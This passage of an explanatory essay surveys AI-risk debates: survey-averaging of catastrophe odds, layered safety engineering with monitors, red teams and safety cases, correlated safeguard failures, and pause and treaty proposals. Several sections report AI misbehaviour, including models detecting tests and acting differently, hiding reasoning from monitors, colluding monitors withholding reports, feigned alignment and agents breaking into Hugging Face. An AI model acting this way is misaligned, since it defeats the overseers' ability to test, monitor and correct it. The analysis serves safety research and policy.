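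### Whether there would be warning signs

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay written after the 2023 extinction statement, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (three Montreal academics and a Google vice president) examine how an extinction would happen. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. Plants probably helped cause the Late Devonian mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of the species that died were presumably more intelligent than plants.

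They say that one species destroys another by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its climate or habitat. AI as it stands can do none of these. It does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and raw materials. It can't physically hunt anybody, and its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people choose to build. Before a superintelligent system could do without humanity, somebody would have to automate mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the supply chains that connect them. Each step would be visible, and people could stop at any of them.

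Richards and colleagues go further and expect a superintelligent system to protect the people it depends on, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. But a system can depend on people without leaving them in charge, just as farmers depend on their animals and still decide almost everything about their lives. The argument gives a reason to think early extinction is less likely, but does little to rule out permanent disempowerment.

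Their list of causes also comes from nature, where no species has designed a disease or paid another to do its work. They consider that AI might manipulate people into building power stations or using weapons for it, and suggest teaching the public to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. That might protect most people, but an AI would need to manipulate only a few.

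The visible steps are an advantage if somebody is willing to stop at them. Companies would announce each step toward making humanity unnecessary as a cheaper factory, and each factory would look worth building. Richards and colleagues show that people would have opportunities to intervene, but this leaves open how likely people are to take them.

### How a survey average of 18.7% became 1.6%

A catastrophe that requires many steps may seem unlikely, because every step has to happen. In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates tried to show this with a calculation. He asked 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument, assuming that somebody builds artificial general intelligence. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of a catastrophe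 from an AI system out of human control.

Bates objected that this ignores how much the answers varied. He had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, because one very low answer makes the whole product low and no high answer can make up for it. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% doesn't change the result.

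To summarise the 5,000 results, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which very low results pull down much further than they do an ordinary mean. It came to 1.6%. The median of the same results was just under 3%, and the ordinary mean was 9.65%. He also reported what happens if each respondent's answers stay together instead of being mixed with other people's:

| Way of averaging | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
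|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | 9.65% | 17.3% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |

Most of the reduction therefore comes from the choice of average. Critics rejected that average because it is the wrong one for finding the chance of an event. Suppose we live in one of two equally likely worlds, and the risk is 1% in one and 49% in the other. Our overall chance of disaster is then 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, and anyone who accepted bets at that price would lose money. Bates's results show the same problem. The risk was 50% or more in about 5% of them, and those cases alone contribute at least 2.5% to the total, which is already more than 1.6%.

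Bates took his method from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no alien civilisations. If a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would be a 50% chance of an empty sky. The average is misleading in that case because the question is how likely it is that there are none. Bates was already asking about a probability, so the ordinary mean gives the answer.

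The geometric mean is easier to justify for combining several people's forecasts of the same event, and Bates defended it partly on those grounds. He agreed that the ordinary mean was clearly right for examples with coins. But even as a summary of opinion, the 1.6% figure is sensitive to extreme answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised it to about 7%.

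Mixing people's answers can also lower the average estimate, because it treats the steps as unrelated. If one forecaster gives all six steps 10% and another gives them all 99%, their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, with a mean of 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to 2.6%. People who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others for the same reason, and mixing removes that connection.

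Bates cared more about the spread than about the 1.6%. He compared the situation to buying a house that has either sound wiring, with a 1% chance of fire each year, or bad wiring, with a 50% chance. A buyer who could find out which it was would act differently in each case, and preparing for the average risk would suit neither. That is a good argument for research into which steps are likely. Until that research is done, though, we face the average risk, which is nearly 10% on Bates's figures.

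### What recent progress has changed

Recent events have most weakened the arguments that the danger is far away. Thorstad suggested that if powerful AI is distant, safety research on today's systems might be irrelevant to later ones, and future generations, who would be richer and better informed, could deal with the problem themselves. That was easier to accept before AI systems won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which experts and superforecasters had thought unlikely, and before researchers such as Christiano began to warn that humans could lose control of AI very soon.

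The weaknesses that Richards and colleagues listed in the AI of their time, including being easily fooled and failing at causal reasoning, are also a poor basis for confidence now. Their expectation that people would see the danger coming in the physical world first is a poor basis too, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need robots.

Progress in software has done much less to weaken the objections about the physical world. AI systems still run on chips that people make, in buildings that people supply with power, and a system that killed everyone today would soon shut down. Thorstad's bottlenecks also remain, since better code alone does not build power stations. These are good reasons to doubt that extinction could follow within days of a breakthrough. They give less reason to dismiss the risk from a system that keeps people alive and working while it takes over their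 decisions.

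## The case for layered safety engineering

Many AI developers, and some people who doubt the predictions of doom, think engineers can make AI safe the way they made aircraft and nuclear reactors safe, by building systems, testing them and fixing what fails. No safeguard works every time, so they want what engineers call *defence in depth*, which means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

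Supporters of layered safety engineering don't have to agree on P(doom). Jason Crawford, who writes about technological progress, calls his version "solutionism". He wants AI enthusiasts to admit its risks, look for them eagerly and work out how to solve them. He counts safety among the achievements of progress. The first cars had no seat belts or turn signals, and early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, so many of them lost their hands. During the twentieth century people began to demand tests before a product went on sale, and companies have tested self-driving cars far more thoroughly than anybody tested the first cars. Crawford also thinks concern for safety can go too far, and blames it for stunting nuclear power and delaying life-saving treatments. But he warns his fellow enthusiasts that if they offer a worried public no plan that lets development continue, governments will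 adopt somebody else's.

### What each layer should catch

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harm severe enough to significantly damage humanity. To prevent misuse, DeepMind plans to test whether a model has dangerous abilities and, if it does, try to keep malicious people from accessing them. To address misalignment, it would first train the model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Because this training could fail, it would also treat the model like an employee who might betray the company, limiting what the model can access and monitoring what it does.

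The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes many of the same layers and adds protections outside the company. The table combines the two accounts.

| Layer | What it should catch | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training for intended behaviour | harmful aims, and requests the model should refuse | human raters sometimes reward flattery or errors they cannot spot |
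| Tests before release | dangerous abilities, and ways round the safeguards | models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them |
| Limits on access and permissions | malicious users, and actions the model has no need to take | many useful tasks require wide access |
| Monitoring in use | attacks, harmful outputs and signs of harmful plans | a model can learn to produce innocent-looking reasoning |
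| Incident response | failures that got past the earlier layers | developers cannot recall a model that others have downloaded |
| Society's own resilience | harm that reaches the outside world | little evidence exists on which measures work against AI |

Developers usually train a model by having people rate its answers, which works less well once the model can do things its raters cannot check. Shah and colleagues propose having a second copy of the model point out flaws in the first copy's work to a human judge. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. Bengio and colleagues write that this can stop people from retraining a model for harmful purposes ten times as effectively as defences added after training, although the model may also lose some useful knowledge.

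Before release, a *red team* tries to make the model misbehave or get round its safeguards. Real attackers may put in more effort than a company's testers, so Shah and colleagues would give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. They would also keep the red team separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to miss the same flaws.

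After a model is released, a cheap automated monitor can check everything it does and pass suspicious cases to a more capable and expensive monitor. People cannot check everything when a chat service has millions of users, and they tend to trust AI systems more than they should. If a monitor finds a problem, the company can block the action, suspend the user or shut the system down.

Even if all these layers worked, they would leave gaps. If one company protects its model and a rival leaves an equally capable one unprotected, an attacker can use the rival's. Shah and colleagues also set aside harm that no single system causes, including a gradual loss of human influence as people hand over more decisions to AI. This omission is serious because the loss could become permanent.

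### Why several layers can fail at once

Suppose a developer has three layers of protection, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures are what engineers call *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause defeats all three layers. These happen 2% of the time (a fifth of 10%). The layers' separate failures add only about 0.05 percentage points, so all three layers fail together about 2% of the time, some twenty times more often than if they were independent.

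*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the two extremes of how failures can be correlated. Ten independent methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If all ten always fail under the same conditions, they are no better than one. The table adds the case in between, where failures are partly correlated.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if a fifth of failures share one cause |
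|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 38 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 49 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 50 |

When layers share a cause of failure, adding seven more to the first three barely improves safety. Reducing the shared cause would help far more. If it accounted for a fiftieth of each layer's failures instead of a fifth, three layers would all fail together only about 0.3% of the time.

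Several shared causes could make an AI developer's safeguards fail together. A model that recognises when people are testing it might pass its tests and also behave well whenever it detects a monitor. A monitor built from the same model could have the same faults. A company rushing to release a product could cut its testing, its monitoring and its security staff in a single decision. Shared causes can also lie outside the system. Bengio and colleagues recall that after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

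### Which alignment methods share weaknesses

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI systems safe through training or design. Three are cheap and fit easily into how companies already build models: having people rate the model's answers, having another AI rate them using written rules, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger system. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds the patterns inside a network that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the results. *Scientist AI*, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and others, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own.

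For each method, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions could defeat it.

| Condition | Methods it could defeat |
|---|---|
| The method costs more than developers will accept | iterated amplification, Scientist AI, perhaps debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | human ratings, AI ratings, weaker supervisor, debate, Scientist AI |
| A model learns early in training to feign good behaviour | human ratings, AI ratings, weaker supervisor, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
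| AI systems collude | AI ratings, weaker supervisor, debate, iterated amplification, perhaps Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general | human ratings, AI ratings, weaker supervisor, debate |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | human ratings, AI ratings, weaker supervisor, debate |
| A model extends its training to new situations in dangerous ways | all except Scientist AI |

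Researchers have already produced the narrow kind of bad behaviour, although it sounds improbable. They trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it began to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

The three cheap methods share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that uses all three has much less protection than it might think. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition in the table could make both fail. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general model trained through debate. Scientist AI avoids most of the weaknesses but would probably perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept the weaker performance and suggest that publicly funded projects might.

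They describe the analysis as exploratory. They counted a weakness whenever a condition gave a method a non-negligible chance of failing, so two methods with the same weakness might still rarely fail at the same time. They also left out testing and monitoring, which Google DeepMind relies on to contain a model whose training has gone wrong. The analysis therefore doesn't estimate the share of failures with a common cause, but it does give good reason not to multiply the failure rates of the usual training methods as if they were independent.

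### Making the argument that a system is safe

A developer with many safeguards still has to show that they are enough. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Writing one forces the developer to state what the conclusion depends on, which gives critics specific claims to challenge. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted.

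Shah and colleagues describe four arguments that a developer could make about misalignment. The simplest, inability, is that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Developers can support this argument by testing the system's abilities. The view that the systems of early 2026 could not yet cause a loss of control is one such argument. Shah and colleagues thought the inability argument suited the models of 2025 but warned that it might soon stop applying.

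Once a system is capable enough to do severe harm, its developer can argue instead that people would notice a harmful action and stop it in time. To test this claim, a red team trains or instructs a model to attempt a harmless substitute for the damage and checks whether the safeguards catch it. The developer also has to rule out collusion, since a misaligned AI monitor might withhold reports of harmful actions.

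The other two arguments concern the model itself. A developer could argue that training must have given the model the right aims, but would have to show that training covered every kind of situation the model might meet. Or researchers could understand the model's internal workings well enough to certify it without trying every input, though Shah and colleagues say nobody is close to being able to do that. So as models improve, developers lose the easiest argument and have to rely on harder ones.

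Developers decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone independent to check that decision before a release.

### Estimating the chance of failure

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace also estimate how likely an accident is. *Probabilistic risk assessment*, which became prominent during the Apollo programme, traces the sequences of events that could lead to an accident and combines their probabilities. Suppose a reactor's cooling pump fails once in 100 years, and its backup fails to start one time in 100. The reactor will lose both about once in 10,000 years, as long as no single fault disables both.

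Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why the likelihood of failure is harder to estimate for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and circuit breakers and work out how often each kind fails, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. Unlike conventional equipment, an AI system might also discover a way to fail that its assessors never listed. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place each likelihood in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, and to record their evidence and assumptions.

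Bands convey uncertainty better than exact figures, but the uncertainty grows with every step. If assessors know the probability of each of three steps only to within a factor of ten, their final estimate could be off by a factor of a thousand. The inputs are also largely expert judgements, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to P(doom) applies to the final number. The method is more useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions, or for finding the step where another safeguard would help most.

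An assessor also has to know what might go wrong. When regulators assess a new drug, they already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, point out that many possible AI disasters have never happened and may never have been imagined. They propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The US government already has insurers do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Exercises like this can uncover dangers a company has overlooked, but they can't show how many remain.

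### Rules for when to stop

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. These frameworks commonly contain if-then commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must strengthen its security and monitoring. Some commitments go further. In the versions Bengio and colleagues reviewed, OpenAI promised to halt development of a model that reached its "Critical" level until the safeguards met a set standard, and Meta promised to stop development at its own critical level.

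A *conditional pause* is a rule to stop if a stated danger threshold is reached before adequate safeguards exist. People who disagree about the risk can accept the same rule, because those who think dangerous AI is decades away expect the rule to cause little disruption, while those who think it is close expect the rule to take effect soon.

More safeguards can compensate for a weak one, but a stopping rule works only if the tests detect the danger and the company then obeys the rule. If each happens 90% of the time, the rule fails in about one case in five. The companies also wrote these rules themselves and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

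The thresholds also do not define how much risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear regulators use explicit numerical limits, but AI companies' frameworks typically do not. Some companies instead consider how much risk a new model adds to the risk from existing models and other technologies. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can accumulate. If each of twenty releases raised the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth, the final chance would be nearly seven times the original, though no single release would have looked alarming.

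### Preparing society for failures

Some harm will get past every safeguard a company has. Bengio and colleagues therefore want societies to be able to resist a shock, keep essential services going, recover and adapt. To defend against a biological attack planned with AI, companies that make DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and health authorities can detect outbreaks early, quarantine people and keep stocks of vaccines and antibiotics. Much of this would also help in a natural epidemic, so governments can justify it without settling any argument about AI. Nobody has much evidence yet of how well such measures work against threats from AI, and some could also help attackers. For example, hackers could use a tool meant to help software makers find and repair weaknesses.

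Narayanan and Kapoor recommend a policy centered on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They want governments to protect whistleblowers and institutions such as the free press, hire more technical experts, fund research on AI risks, and require companies to report accidents. They would also encourage defenders, such as the developers who repair software, to use AI. They hope that people with very different views of the danger can support all these measures.

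Some of their other proposals are harder to agree on. They favour more competition between AI developers, including the open release of models, and several regulators rather than one, so that society does not depend on a few companies or a single agency. They acknowledge that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Once a company releases a model openly, it can no longer limit who uses it, monitor what they do or withdraw it. Open release may therefore strengthen society's defences but remove some of the company's safeguards. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether relying on a few companies is more dangerous than losing those safeguards, which engineering alone will not settle.

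Resilience is most useful against disasters that leave people able to recover. Forecasters consider those much more likely than extinction, and a society that contains them quickly may prevent some from getting worse. Resilience offers much less protection against an AI system that keeps working to stop people from recovering.

### Whether engineers would get a second attempt

Anyone who plans to build, test and correct AI has to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's warning that humanity would not get a second attempt. Shah and colleagues partly agree. For most risks they favour releasing a technology in stages and correcting problems as they appear, but they say this is not good enough for the most severe harms. They mention the Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis before testing a bomb. AI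 developers lack the kind of well-tested theory that let those scientists calculate the danger.

Google DeepMind's plan relies instead on gradual progress. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power and research effort do. If that is right, engineers can learn from weaker systems first, as MacAskill expects. But progress could still be fast under this assumption. If AI systems took over much of the research, several generations of AI could appear within a few months. Shah and colleagues hope that AI would also speed up safety research, but admit that it might speed up other AI research more.

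Engineers can also learn from failures they stage themselves. A red team can make a model attempt harm to see whether the safeguards would work before any model attempts harm of its own accord. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can learn without a disaster, but it becomes weaker as AI systems surpass the red team, which may not think of everything a more capable system would try.

The plan is also limited mainly to AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the new dangers of superintelligence to later research. Shah and colleagues expect well-aligned AI systems to do much of that research and to align their own successors. Those systems would have to be truly aligned, because monitoring and restricted access might stop a misaligned model from doing severe damage but could not make it do its best to align the next one.

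Layered engineering is therefore a credible plan for systems about as capable as very skilled people. For far more capable systems, it depends on research that nobody has done yet, and the objection from Yudkowsky and Soares remains strong. A supporter of layered engineering could accept this and still oppose an immediate pause, but insist on pausing if systems are about to exceed the capabilities for which safeguards have been tested.

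### Whether safety work makes the eventual failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards could do harm even if they work. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb higher before she fell, and she might die instead of breaking a few bones.

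Their argument about AI has the same four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen at some point. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be.
3. Safety measures postpone the first failure until AI is more powerful.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

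If all four claims are true, people should not make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues do not object to safety measures in general. Their argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, for example, because that does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

They expect some readers to reply that safeguards might improve faster than the danger grows, but they doubt it for three reasons. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect safety requires much more precision than causing damage does. Even if safeguards kept pace on average, a temporary lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would do more damage.

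These are good reasons to expect imperfect safeguards, but they do not make failure certain within any period that matters to people now. A constant 1% risk each year gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in a century. If the risk started at 1% and halved every year, the chance of ever having a failure would stay below 2%. Even if human error kept the risk from falling below 0.01% a year, that minimum would add only about one percentage point per century.

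The argument is also about the first failure, but the total harm is what matters. Suppose that without safeguards there would be an AI disaster every year for ten years, each twice as damaging as the one before. If the first causes one unit of damage, the total is 1,023. If safeguards prevent the disasters in the odd-numbered years, the first failure is twice as damaging, but the total falls to 682. Postponing the first failure increases the total harm only if an earlier, smaller failure would have prevented later ones.

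Cappelen and colleagues discuss this possibility using a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If nobody can save the town or the city, people should obviously save the village. But losing the village might frighten the townspeople into protecting themselves. Leaving the city aside, reducing the town's risk by about seven percentage points would outweigh the 2,000 deaths. Counting only deaths, people would not have to learn very much from a small disaster for it to prevent more deaths than it caused.

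People can learn from failures that kill nobody, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Red teams, incident reports and monitors can all provide such warnings, as long as companies publish the findings.

Other safety work can increase risk. Training a model on human ratings makes it less likely to insult users or help criminals, but it also makes the model more useful, which helps companies sell it and fund more powerful ones. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor that reads its reasoning, it may continue the behaviour but learn to hide the reasoning that would have warned them.

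## The case for a pause, and how it would be enforced

Anyone who relies on layered safeguards has to notice when a system outgrows them, and then stop. People who want a pause doubt that AI companies will do either. They want companies to stop training more capable models while safety research and the law catch up. Existing models would stay in use. As 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT exactly as they do now.

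### Why supporters want to stop

Supporters of a pause argue that AI is becoming harder to check as it becomes more capable. When researchers tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, it identified the situation as a test about half the time, which makes the results less reassuring. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

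Competition discourages waiting, because a company that delays a model to test it better gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Countries face similar pressure. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level general AI, although they see no clear sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence.

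Supporters also think a pause is most useful before anyone trains a dangerous model. Barnett (2026) explains in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but anyone with a copy can run it on a few. Governments would therefore have to watch a fairly small number of large data centres before the model is trained, but small clusters of chips all over the world afterwards. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because the files of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no country could prove to another that it had destroyed every copy.

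Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce such a model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, therefore wants governments to preserve their ability to stop AI development, which he thinks would cost relatively little now. Someone who considers the danger remote could agree with that. But his argument doesn't show when governments should stop development. The same uncertainty has applied to every frontier model since GPT-4, and none has caused a catastrophe.

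*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to pause early rather than late. During a pause, a company still holds a model that carries some danger, and this exposure accumulates for as long as it waits. Meanwhile the computing power available to it grows, so after the pause it moves faster through the later, riskier levels of capability and spends less time exposed at each one. The net effect is:

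change in exposure = exposure while waiting − exposure saved after resuming

In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to total exposure and removes 0.201, for a net reduction of 0.173. If the pause starts later, the company holds a more dangerous model while it waits, and a pause that starts after about 13 months raises the risk. These results assume that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed, and that computing power keeps growing. Without that growth, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds exposure.

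### Building the tools first

The mildest proposal is to prepare for a slowdown without yet imposing one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, head of the company Safe Superintelligence, commented that the plan would work only if it was international, and that carrying it out badly could make things worse.

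Amodei followed in September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026), he proposed that independent monitors check whether companies were developing AI safely, and committed Anthropic to this immediately. OpenAI said it would do the same. He also wanted democracies to set safety standards together and find ways to make Chinese developers comply, but none of these steps would by itself halt a training run.

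*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes what deliberate pacing might involve. The government would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Companies that passed that point would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, but they want preparation to start now because their preferred form of pacing would be impossible without it.

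A company head can support all this and keep training larger models, which makes the proposal easy to sign. But it is also the only proposal here that doesn't require its supporters to agree that it is time to stop.

### Bans that last until a condition is met

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, would keep a ban in place until there is scientific consensus and public support for lifting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed it. The statement does not set a limit on computing power or say who would judge whether scientists agree. Developers could also keep improving ordinary models and argue about when the next one would count as superintelligent.

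In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit the development and use of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency for AI. The pause on advanced AI could therefore end as soon as officials had written the rules, even if researchers had not learned to control more capable systems.

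The calls became more urgent in November, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Sanders said the new Democratic majority must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona demanded the same two measures and said they could not wait until 2027. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, called for an immediate stop to training new frontier models, then a deal with China to make the stop international. He pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, backed a temporary global pause after a march in London against human extinction from AI.

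A national pause could be simple to begin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options. The easiest is for the government to order a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. To enforce it, the government could require companies to use all their computing power for *inference* (running finished models). Governments could then move to arrangements that would work better but are harder to carry out.

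### A treaty led by the United States and China

A national pause would not bind foreign developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Under their draft treaty, published in November 2025, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that would try to include all other countries.

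The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | ban |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | no approval needed |
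| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | ban |

The main limit is lower than the training compute of many 2025 models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. People could keep using such models but would need a special exemption to train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

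To enforce these limits, governments would put AI chips where inspectors could watch them. Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s together cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, even at full speed, would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. In an emergency that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it.

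The most unusual provisions restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP a little over six years from now would match one trained with 10²⁷ today. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly, as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, did by a factor of about seven. Governments would therefore prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade inspection, but allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. They would rely on interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers to find violations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

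Treaty members would deny AI chips and chip-making equipment to non-member countries. If someone tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

The treaty has no fixed end and might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might be too short.

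Much of the draft treaty follows the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues insist that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, and by that standard a treaty with the same record would have failed. Such a treaty might still be valuable if it delayed the first superintelligence by twenty years and researchers used the time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and give governments powers they could abuse, and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

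### Chips that cannot train new models

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause", which depends less on inspecting how people use chips. Fithian and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher at Berkeley, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run trained models. The pause might last ten years. The United States and China would both have to want it, and each would join only if it could verify that the other was complying.

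Inference-only chips are possible because training requires certain operations that running a finished model does not. Designers can restrict a chip's ability to perform those operations. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explains that designers can also build one approved model permanently into the circuits. Such chips already exist, but they have had limited appeal because developers replace their models so often. In the English version, published by Mint, the three writers argue that a pause would make these chips more attractive. Their proposal would also let scientists use training-capable chips for declared research in places under international supervision.

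Governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones became available. In the meantime, inspectors would have to check that nobody was training frontier models on the old ones. Eichengreen and his co-authors warn that the developers of existing frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them. Another weakness is that existing models would keep running. Barnett points out that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on better methods through inference alone, and somebody could then use those methods to train models on hidden chips.

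The proposals differ in what they would stop and when they would let it resume:

| Proposal | What would stop | Who would act | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | nothing yet | the US government, with other countries | not applicable |
| Statement on Superintelligence | development of superintelligence | not specified | scientific consensus and public support |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, as Common Dreams reports it | superintelligence, and for a time other advanced AI | the US government | federal rules exist, for the temporary pause |
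| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | large training runs and related research | a coalition led by the United States and China | the main dangers are under control |
| Hardwired pause, as Nautilus describes it | frontier training and production of chips for it | the United States and China, ideally with others | about ten years |

A pause with a fixed term is easier for governments to accept, but it could end before anyone knows how to control superintelligence. Ending the pause only when a condition such as scientific consensus is met suits the danger better, though a few determined doubters could argue for decades that it had not been met.

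### How inspectors would look for cheating

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats the feasibility of slowing AI, especially between countries, as one of the hard questions. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the practical problem into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and checking how people use them.

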